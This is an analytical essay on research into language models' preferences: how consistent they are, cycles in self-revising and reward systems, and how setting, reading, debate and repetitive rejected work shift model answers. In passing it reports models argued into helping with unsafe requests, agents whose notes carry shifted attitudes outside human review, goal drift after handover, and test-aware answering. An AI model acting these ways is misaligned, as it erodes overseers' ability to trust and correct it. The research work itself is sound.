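Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and that the tickets cost $250 and $300. The traveler would gain $50 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the second is better by $30. But when the model compares the offers directly, it estimates that the second ticket's price could rise by only $10 before the traveler was indifferent. The item test compares these two estimates, which differ by $20, or about 7% of the average ticket price. Both favor the second flight, so the choice doesn't change. If the direct estimate had been −$10, the two methods would have favored different flights.

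No pair of values reproduces all three answers. The closest pair, about $307 and $373, is off by about $6.67 on each answer. Ford and colleagues use the root mean squared error, the typical size of these errors, to measure how badly the best single scale fits.

The path test uses only comparisons between offers. If the model values a third offer at $15 more than the first flight, and the second flight at $5 more than the third offer, it should value the second flight at $20 more than the first. Its direct answer of $10 is inconsistent with these comparisons too.

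In July 2026, the researchers asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. Each question briefly described the person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. In the table, the misfit is the error of the best single scale as a percentage of the average price. A failure is a statistically significant disagreement between two estimates, and a reversal is a case where the estimates clearly favor different offers.

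| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Path test failures | Item test failures | Item test reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% | 10.4% |
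| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% | 2.1% |

All six models failed the overall test of a single scale. Five failed it for all nine combinations of product type and description, and Qwen failed it for four. Qwen's misfit was similar to the others' for flights and apartments and the largest for hotels, so its low failure rates don't make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes misfit harder to detect.

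The hotel figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Each flight fit had 19 adjustable values to explain 38 answers, while each hotel fit had only three to explain 23, so the hotel fits could accommodate much less inconsistency. The hotel prices also ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night.

In a smaller test, Ford and colleagues divided a change, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. As the number of steps grew, the total across the steps moved further from the direct answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average discrepancy rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16. The test used only four changes, but it suggests that small errors can accumulate along a path rather than cancel out.

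These results show that the answers depend on the form of the question, but they don't show which form better reflects the person's preferences. The study had no human participants, and people are inconsistent about prices too. It also assumed a dollar is worth the same at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget.

### What a cycle can cost

Economists measure the cost of a preference cycle by how much money a trader could extract from it. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with two purchases. A shopper pays $11 for one basket of goods when another basket costs $8. Later, after prices change, the shopper pays $9 for the second basket when the first costs $7. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each time and exchanged it for the shopper's choice at the full price could make $3 and then $2, or 25% of the $20 the shopper spent.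 Kader's data come from households, but the calculation would apply to any agent that makes purchases at changing prices.

An AI system that revises itself can lose time to a cycle without any trader. Some systems repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions and keep a new version if it beats the current one. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove that such a loop can run forever without progress. Their example has three versions, scored on three kinds of task:

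| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose the system accepts any version that does better than the current one on most of the tasks. B replaces A because it wins on tasks 2 and 3. C then replaces B by winning on tasks 1 and 3, and A replaces C by winning on tasks 1 and 2. If the system keeps proposing the versions in this order, it accepts every one and never stops, even with perfectly accurate scores. The same can happen when a language model judges which version is better, if its preferences contain a cycle. The proof shows that such loops are possible, but not how often real systems enter them.

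### Choosing a remedy

To prevent the loop, Hamm and Zhang propose giving each version a single score, such as its average across tasks, and accepting a new version only if it scores higher by a fixed margin. If the margin exceeds the measurement error, every accepted version is truly better on average, so the system cannot return to one it has replaced.

A single score requires someone to decide how much each task counts, and it can hide serious losses. In one constructed example, the system rejects any change that lowers a task's score by more than 0.02 from its current level. It then accepts 25 changes that each lower the score on task 1 by 0.019 and raise the score on task 2 by more. The average rises from 0.45 to 0.65 while the score on task 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.325. Comparing each task with its starting level, or with the best level reached so far, prevents this gradual loss. In experiments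 where a language model edited prompts, at least one type of task deteriorated badly in 13 of 30 runs without such a check and in none with it. However, the check also makes the system reject more improvements.

Reporting the components separately avoids having to weigh them. It also matches users' experience, since each user gets an answer from one component rather than an average. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings in the car dilemmas, although some of their components disagreed. But components are worth reporting only if they improve predictions for new pairs and persist when the wording and order stay the same. Otherwise, it is safer to report the choice percentages and point out the cycles.

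A developer who trains a model on comparisons can also keep the cycles in the reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic term to Bradley–Terry:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=u_A-u_B+v_A^{\top}Wv_B$$

Each option has a utility $u$ and a list of numbers $v$, and the matrix $W$ makes the last (cyclic) term change sign when A and B are swapped. For the agent with three orderings, all the utilities are equal and the cyclic term is 0.69 for A against B, B against C and C against A. These values reproduce the two-thirds majorities exactly.

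An earlier method used only the cyclic term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length of $v$, there are cycles to which this method cannot add an option that beats every member. The combined model can add such an option by giving it a higher utility. When built on the small model Gemma-2B-it, the combined model improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%, a modest practical gain.

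A cyclic reward model doesn't identify a best option, so training needs a different goal. One candidate is the von Neumann winner, the strategy that does best against its strongest opponent. In the example with three orderings, any single option loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. Picking among A, B and C at random with equal probability wins half the time against each of them, and no strategy can guarantee more.

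Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, extend this idea to several criteria. They had a language model compare answers using either a whole checklist or one item at a time. Separating the items made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them. The researchers then trained a model to do well on its weakest criterion, against opponents close to its starting version.

Their method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard and from 37.1 to 55.4 on AlpacaEval, two tests in which a language model judges the answers. A version trained on one overall judgment scored 44.2 and 55.3, so separating the criteria helped only on Arena-Hard. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of handling cycles, because both versions were trained to do well against a strong opponent.

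Keeping the cycles may improve training, but it limits what an auditor can calculate. An exchange rate requires the value of A relative to C to be the same whether the auditor compares them directly or through B. When the cyclic term is large, the two comparisons give different values, so no single exchange rate describes the agent's choices.

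## Testing whether the setting changes the preferences

A utility scale may fit a model's answers to standalone questions but still mispredict its choices in actual use, which usually come up in the middle of a task. To test for this, a researcher keeps the two options the same, changes the task around them and compares the answers. Answers also shift somewhat with the wording and the temperature, so the researcher has to vary those too and check that the task's effect is clearly larger before concluding that the task matters.

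### The same choice in five settings

Trhlik and colleagues ran this test on five models and collected more than 1.2 million choices. A typical prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", followed by the two options and an instruction to reason within that task. In other prompts the task was a news article, a school essay or a video blog script, and a neutral version contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) before choosing. Every pair of options appeared in both orders.

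In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). For each model, question and pair of settings, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between the two settings. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests.

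The controls covered one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). Chance would produce about 5%, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrasing had little. However, the paraphrases were mild, such as replacing "writing" with "composing".

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and an attempt to shut the model down. The models compared every pair 20 times in each setting, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian scale to each setting. The overall order changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every setting. But in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly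 between at least two settings.

These two results are compatible. The rank correlation of $n$ items is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places an item moves. With 50 items and a correlation of 0.96, the squared moves add up to 833, which corresponds to a typical move of about four places. A list can therefore keep its overall shape while many neighboring items trade places. The 60.8% also gives each outcome ten chances to differ, one for each pair of settings. For a single pair of settings, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly.

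### Which models and outcomes moved most

| Model | Rank changes that were significant | Average change in rank, out of 50 places | Median variation in utility ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive to the setting and Llama-3.1-8B the least. The first and last columns support this, but the outcomes moved about as far in Llama-3.1-8B as in Claude. A likely explanation is that Claude answers more consistently, which makes a shift of a given size easier to detect. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's movement may be noise.

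Outcomes about animals moved most, by 3.1 places on average, followed by human lives at 2.9. Outcomes about the model's own survival and about the power of AI systems each moved 2.7 places, money 2.1 and world events 1.4. The researchers attribute this order to how far each domain has an objective basis. It may also reflect how closely the outcomes in each domain are spaced in utility. The 14 human-life outcomes are all small benefits, each one death averted or one healthy year added in one of seven regions, so a slight change in utility can reorder them. The world events range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and reordering those would take a much larger change. The researchers acknowledge this uneven spacing in an appendix.

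Some of the changes concern questions a safety evaluator would ask. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script and for none in the other settings. The Reddit setting changed rankings the most across the five models. For Claude, it raised the rank of owing money and of a housing crash.

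### A bare question is a setting too

The results don't support the idea that a neutral prompt, a question with no task around it, reveals the model's underlying preferences and that each task then distorts them. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt was the second most divergent setting after Reddit. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further toward the Global North in the neutral setting than they did on average, and further toward the Global South in the video script.

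On the questions of taste, Llama-3.3-70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones when the prompt was neutral, and 0.7 places above them in the video script. Paraphrasing changed these figures by at most a third of a place. An earlier audit by Francisco Kerche and colleagues, which used bare questions, concluded that an OpenAI model systematically favors the Global North. An audit that uses bare questions probably measures the bias near its maximum.

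The models' reasoning also had a distinct style in the neutral setting. It was formal, contained more hedges such as "perhaps" than in any other setting, and usually reached a verdict only in the last third. A bare question doesn't specify a reader or a purpose, so the model's answer depends on whatever its training has made usual for such questions.

Earlier robustness checks therefore show only that a model's utilities are robust within one setting. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings and after long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But each prompt ended in a bare question, and the software text gave the model no reason to answer it differently.

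### How much exchange rates vary

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes varied by a factor of 2.47 across the five settings. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in each setting, divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, ignored the sign, and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. The factor of 2.47 is the average of the five medians in the table above.

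Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 1.2 and 0.8 in one setting, a ratio of 1.5. In another setting they have utilities of 1.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 3.75. The ratio has grown 2.5-fold, close to the reported figure, although neither utility changed by more than 0.4.

Small errors in measurement can change such ratios a lot when the denominator is small. If the measured utility of B could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the first ratio could lie anywhere from 1.33 to 1.71, and the second anywhere from 3 to 5. As B approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. This probably explains much of the extreme variation in the data. For one pair in twenty, Mistral's ratio varied more than 155-fold. Ignoring the sign causes a different problem, since the ratio stays the same when an outcome goes from 0.4 above "no change" to 0.4 below it.

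The choice of zero also matters, because a model may value "no change" differently from one setting to the next. If the utility of "no change" rises by 0.6 and nothing else moves, the utilities of A and B measured from it fall from 1.2 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.2. Their ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3, even though the model chooses between A and B as before. Such a shift alters the ratio of every pair. At least one seems to have occurred, because Mistral strongly disfavored "no change" in the Reddit setting.

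Sampling error inflates the figure further, because the largest of five noisy measurements always exceeds the smallest. If the true ratio never changed and each measurement was typically off by a factor of 1.5, the largest would still be about 2.5 times the smallest. Errors that big are unlikely for most outcomes, since each utility in each setting is estimated from 980 answers, but they are likely for outcomes whose utility is close to zero. A paraphrase control would show how much variation to expect when the task stays the same, but the researchers ran that control only on the country questions.

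Even a perfectly measured ratio of utilities would differ from the exchange rates Mazeika and colleagues calculated. Those rates compare amounts of equal utility, so they also depend on the slope of the logarithmic curve that relates each good's utility to its quantity. The table applies such a curve to the example.

| | First setting | Second setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of one unit of A | 1.2 | 1.5 | |
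| Utility of one unit of B | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Ratio of the utilities | 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.5-fold |
| Units of B worth one unit of A, if the slope for B is 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2-fold |
| Units of B worth one unit of A, if the slope for B is 0.3 | 3.8 | 39 | 10-fold |

The 2.47 may therefore overstate or understate how much the earlier kind of exchange rate would vary. The paper describes this figure as a change in how many lives in one region equal one life in another, but its outcomes include only one life or one life-year per region, so it has no curve from which to calculate that number. The same problem affects its statement that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, because that figure, 1.89, compares the utility of a life with the utility of a fixed sum. However, the study included five gains of money, from $1 to $100 million, and the researchers have published their data, so someone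 could estimate the sum that matches a life in each setting, at least where that sum is no more than $100 million.

The variation also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately, the median variation in its ratios fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. Writing out its reasoning apparently either lets the setting affect the choice more or adds variation of its own.

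The evidence that settings change rankings is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 2.47 figure. A researcher who wants a more reliable measure of the size of the change can report how much the log-odds of each choice differ between settings, which doesn't require a zero point for utility or division by a small utility.

### Values expressed in real conversations

The prompts in these experiments are artificial, because real users seldom ask a model to choose between preventing a death and receiving a million dollars. Studies of actual conversations avoid this problem, but they can't control the options the model faces. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) catalogued 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations. Some, such as transparency, appeared consistently across contexts, while many depended on the context.

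Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, builds on that catalogue. The researchers grouped the values into 339 broader ones and had a Claude model mark which of them appeared in each of 309,815 conversations. These involved subjective tasks and were spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They found four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remained after these controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

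The differences between models were small. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Guessing the model from one conversation would be little better than chance, although the averages over many conversations differ clearly.

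Claude also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude to assess the same business plan might form different views of how good it is. The company doesn't know how much of this variation is desirable, since languages differ in conversational norms and in the amount and kind of text available for training.

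This is consistent with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between languages. Claude may rank outcomes in much the same order in Hindi and Russian and still phrase its feedback differently. The values Claude expressed are also weaker evidence of its preferences than choices would be, because nobody asked it to choose between two options. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes the values only as patterns in Claude's responses and doesn't attribute them to Claude as an agent.

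The comparison of languages has two further limits. Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the conversations and was one of the three models under study, may read warmth differently in different languages. Anthropic checked for this with 800 translated conversations but could not rule it out. People who write in Hindi may also differ from people who write in Russian in ways that the controls miss. Because the researchers controlled for the task, they can't tell from their results how much the task itself changes Claude's values.

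### No fixed preferences, or fixed ones that respond to the task

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, rather than a single system of preferences. But a model may instead have fixed preferences that take the task into account, and choose differently because a good subject for a video can be a poor one for a news article. Similarly, a person can recommend one film to a colleague and another to a child without having changed their taste in films. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects.

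An evaluator who needs to predict choices in one known task can measure them in that task and ignore the dispute. The dispute matters for untested tasks. Fixed preferences would let an evaluator predict choices in new settings from choices in old ones, but if the stances in different settings were unrelated, each setting would need its own measurement.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, make the second possibility precise. In their framework, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties, attends to some of them, and chooses by a fixed ranking of bundles. The context can change which properties the agent attends to, as when something makes a shopper think about dieting. The properties may also involve the context themselves. In one of their examples, a dinner guest takes the second-largest slice of cake because taking the largest would be impolite.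 Adding an even larger slice changes which one the guest takes. A ranking that includes politeness explains this change, which no ranking of the slices alone can do.

Under the framework, "owing $10,000" and "owing $10,000 in a Reddit post" may be different options for Claude. Claude may have chosen debt because it makes a better story for a post, in which case the choice would reveal little about how it values debt. This doubt is stronger for the video script, because the model had to speak as the user who would deliver it.

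This kind of explanation is cheap, however. A researcher who may add new properties after seeing the choices can account for any pattern at all. Dietrich and List suggest a better use of the framework, which is to predict choices in contexts that nobody has observed. A simple version for language models would be

$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)} = v + w\,s$$

where $v$ is the fixed difference in value between A and B, $s$ is how much better A suits the task than B, and $w$ is the weight that the model gives to suitability. Independent judges would have to rate $s$ before the test. Suppose they rate it +1 for a news article and −2 for a video script, and the model chooses A 71% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. The log-odds are 0.9 and −0.6, so $w$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.4. If the judges rate the options equally suitable for a school essay, the model should choose A there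 60% of the time. One success would prove little. But if a single weight predicted hundreds of choices in new settings nearly as well as a repeat of the measurement would, there would be no need to posit separate stances. If the predictions were no better than those from a scale that ignores the setting, the appeal to suitability would have failed.

A second test would vary the user's wishes and the task separately. A prompt could ask for a Reddit post but explain that the user wants the model's own judgment of the two outcomes, and that the post will only report that judgment. If the difference between settings disappeared, the model's guesses about the user's expectations probably caused it. That explanation would be much less plausible if the difference persisted.

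Which of two countries has the higher life expectancy does not depend on whether the answer will appear in a video or an essay, so a model that responded sensibly to the task would give the same answer in both. Yet Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences between settings in 31% of their tests on the two factual questions, compared with 40% on the questions of taste. One factual question, about democracy, leaves some room for interpretation, but Claude's answers to the other, about life expectancy, also differed between six of the ten pairs of settings. The factual differences were small. The gap in rank between northern and southern countries varied across settings by 0.4 places on the factual questions and by 1.9 on the others. Some of the sensitivity to settings is therefore due to error or framing, but the larger shifts on questions of taste could still be reasonable adjustments.

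Evidence from inside the models suggests that their preferences depend on context but share some internal mechanisms. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between tasks and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict those utilities from the model's internal activity. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's scores for unseen tasks correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities. The pattern of activity that the probe identified also affects choices. When the researchers added it to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other, the share of choices for the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which of the two received the addition.

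When a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character, the probe's ordering of harmful and harmless tasks reversed. Over the full range of tasks, the evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. The probe was trained only on the assistant, but its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's utilities. That correlation is weak, but it would have been negative if the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the characters and found no clear evidence of one.

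This counts against the idea that every character shares one stable set of underlying preferences. It also counts against the idea that a model's choices have nothing to do with preferences, since something inside Gemma tracks and controls which option it picks at that moment. But telling a model to be evil is a much stronger intervention than asking it for a news article, so it would be more informative to apply the probe to the same outcomes in the five writing settings. If the probe's scores stayed constant while the choices changed, the task would be overriding a stable evaluation. If the scores changed with the choices, the evaluation itself would depend on the setting, and we could find out whether it followed a fixed rule only by testing predictions for new settings.

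## Testing whether experience changes an agent's preferences

An agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of its own actions, messages from people and the documents it has read. A language model bases each new choice on this record, so its preferences may change during a session even without further training. To test for this, researchers measure the agent's preferences before and after it works, reads or argues. They then compare the results with those of control copies that had a different experience or none.

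The control is necessary because answers also vary by chance. If a model supports a statement with probability $p$ every time, two independent answers will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and 42% when it is 0.7, even if nothing happened between them.

Language models make the test easier in one respect. All fresh copies of a model start out the same, so the researcher can take the first measurement from one group of copies and the second from another. Using separate groups helps because an agent that can see its earlier answer may repeat it to stay consistent, which would hide a change.

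### Debating, reading and researching

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of experiences. They measured both what models said and which tools (software functions) the models chose to call. Each tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests approval of veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each choice reflected.

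In the debates, two models took opposite sides for up to ten rounds. In the persuasion trials, one model tried to change the other's mind. Both used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused as unsafe, and the researchers ran each three times. In the reading trials, the models received up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, half conservative and half progressive. In the research trials, they searched the web for such material themselves. The researchers measured the effects of reading and research with 51 political survey questions.

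In the table, the first number is the percentage of stated answers that changed, and the second is the percentage of tool choices that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
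| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Debate and persuasion changed far more answers than reading did, but the questions were also different. The models already gave different answers to the unsafe requests, so at least one model was probably easy to persuade. The debate figures therefore don't show how often a model changes its answer to an ordinary question.

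The smaller figures are hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-5's tool choices changed about 10% of the time after reading and after research. A model that always had a 95% chance of picking its favored tool would show almost the same rate with no change of preference. In every model, the tool-choice figures for reading and research are within five percentage points of each other, although reading put much more political text in front of the model. If the text had caused most of these changes, there should have been clearly more of them after reading.

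The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise alone would not move answers consistently toward whatever the model had read. After conservative texts, GPT-5's stated answers moved a net 7.2 percentage points toward conservative positions, and after progressive texts they moved a net 1.4 points toward progressive ones. The average net movement was 4.3 points, while 13.5% of answers changed. About a third of the changed answers must therefore have moved away from the text's position, which suggests many of the changes were noise.

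The models' stated answers and actions also changed at different speeds. Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated answers came in the early rounds, whereas tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test followed by a questionnaire would therefore catch most of the change in stated answers but miss much of the change in tool choices. The reason for the delay is unclear. A tool choice may change only once the model's position passes some threshold, or a long conversation may affect how the model approaches the task as well as which side it favors.

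The effect of conservative texts tended to grow as the models read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts usually had their effect early or not at all. The researchers suggest that conservative texts could shift the models' answers further because those answers leaned progressive at the start.

However, an evaluator who knows only a model's starting position cannot predict which way discussion will move it. *Physics of Agents* (2026) describes communities of identical agents that discussed political statements for eight rounds. The share of communities leaning right rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma-3n-E4B, further in the direction it already favored, and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, against its initial lean. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed near 53%.

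### When a change of mind is reasonable

A large shift isn't bad in itself, because a model that never changed its answers would be useless for research or advice. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how agents' beliefs change over time, distinguishes revision in response to evidence from drift of opinion. A quarter of its cases concern health, partly because medical consensus gives a standard for judging whether a revision was justified. Another quarter concern politics, where revision is harder to tell apart from drift.

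Where there is no such standard, it can help to look at which kinds of argument change a model's answers. Geng and colleagues had the persuading model use one of five techniques. Facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated answers, appeals to empathy 65.7%, endorsements by high-status people 64.4%, social norms 62.9% and shared values 60.8%. For DeepSeek V3.1, endorsements (42.2%) worked slightly better than facts (37.8%). An endorsement can be evidence on a technical question, but it should seldom settle a moral dilemma. Endorsements worked about as well as facts, which suggests that the models changed their answers largely because they were argued with, whatever the content of the argument.

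A researcher can also randomly assign which side's argument a model reads. Someone who picks up a book known to defend one side already expects arguments for that side, and should move toward it only if the arguments are better than expected. If a model moves toward whichever side the researcher assigns, the researcher can choose its conclusion in advance, and the martingale test for steering detects this. The reading results fit this pattern. The texts included well-known works such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, whose arguments probably appeared in the models' training data, so they offered little new evidence to justify a change.

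To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers replaced the sentences most relevant to each survey question with a redaction mark. After Grok 4 read three conservative texts, 90% of its answers to ten selected questions shifted, and 90% still shifted when the 200 most relevant sentences were redacted. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text changes beliefs more than specific information does. But when Grok 4 read only those 200 sentences, 90% of its answers shifted too. A political book's outlook recurs throughout, so either the 200 sentences or the rest of the text may have been enough to convey it. The test shows that redacting the most relevant sentences doesn't prevent the shift, but it can't separate the effect of framing from that of information.

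For unsafe requests, the direction of the change matters more than its size. The percentages in the table combine cases where a model was persuaded to refuse a dangerous request, which made it safer, with cases where it was persuaded to help, which made it more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4 often held to its refusal and persuaded the other model that the request was harmful. A developer should want a model to be willing to consider arguments about factual claims but reluctant to consider a stranger's arguments for ignoring an instruction.

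### Repetitive work

An experience can also change a model's answers without containing any argument. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (February 2026), Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen told agents that they were "Worker C" on a four-person team that summarized technical documents. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

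- The manager either accepted the work quickly with specific feedback or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin toss or a rule that favored a system operated by humans.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Some agents heard that low performers might be shut down and replaced, and others heard nothing about consequences.

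This gives 32 combinations, with 115 sessions each if the researchers divided them evenly. After the work, the agents rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers didn't need a survey beforehand, because random assignment ensured that the groups differed only in how they were treated.

Repeated rejection made all three models more likely to question the system's legitimacy, most clearly by agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. Pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement had no large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution and labor unions, but the other two models didn't.

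The average shift was only 2% to 5% along the scale, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardized effect was −0.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by convention is medium to large. This measure, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Claude's effect was large because its answers varied so little. If its shift was 0.3 points, the spread within each group was only about half a point.

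If scores are normally distributed, a $d$ of −0.6 means that a random agent from the rejected group would express less faith in the system than a random agent from the other group about 66% of the time. An effect of this size is easy to detect over hundreds of sessions. But a change from 4.0 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale is too small to count as adopting Marxism, and it may not affect any decision the agent makes.

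The experiment also doesn't show which part of the treatment mattered. The rejected agents did more rounds of work, accumulated more text, and received more criticism and less explanation than the others. A control group that went through five or six rounds with useful feedback would separate the effect of length and repetition from the effect of arbitrary rejection.

### Notes that carry a change into new sessions

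A change that exists only in the text of a session disappears when the session ends. Many agents, however, write notes about what they have learned for use in later sessions. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future copy of themselves that would work in a different setting. New copies then read the notes and did the easy version of the job.

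The copies that received notes from rejected agents expressed shifted attitudes on average, even though nobody had treated them badly. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A filter for political statements would probably have let it through.

A new worker could reasonably learn from such a note that this employer enforces its rules arbitrarily. But one bad manager is weak evidence about whether society needs restructuring, so the note's effect on answers to that question looks more like a change of tone or role than a careful update. The researchers call the follow-up preliminary because it was small.

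Agents can also pick up a change in preferences from another agent's full transcript, which matters when one model takes over another's unfinished work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that models that kept to their instructions when working alone often failed to do so after a handover. The experiment builds on an earlier one with simulated stock traders.

### Role-play and awareness of being tested

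Hall told ThePrint that he suspects repeated rejection leads a model to adopt the persona of someone in an unpleasant workplace (*Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why*, 2026). Models are trained on a great deal of writing by and about frustrated workers, and an agent in their position may write as they do. A reader of Imas's version of the post argues that this is "context-sensitive persona adoption", not preference drift.

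The objection is right that the results don't require a lasting change inside the model, let alone a grievance. But a preference is a disposition to choose, so a persona that changes an agent's choices changes its preferences for as long as it lasts. The practical question is how easily the persona ends. To test this, a researcher could tell some of the agents that the job is over, give them an unrelated task and repeat the survey. If the shift disappears, a company can undo it by starting a new session without the old notes. If it persists, it will be harder to undo. As the same reader points out, passing on notes outside human review is a problem under either description.

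Awareness of being tested is a more serious problem for the survey. The researchers saw clear signs of it in some of the agents' writing. Five unexplained rejections followed by questions about labor unions make the purpose of the study fairly obvious, and an agent may give the answers that seem to fit. This could create a difference between the groups unless agents in both suspected a test equally often and reacted in the same way. Excluding the agents that mention a test wouldn't solve this, since the treatment itself may influence which agents mention it. A better approach is to measure the preference in a way that doesn't look like a survey. Hall told ThePrint that follow-up studies were placing the agents in more isolated software environments.

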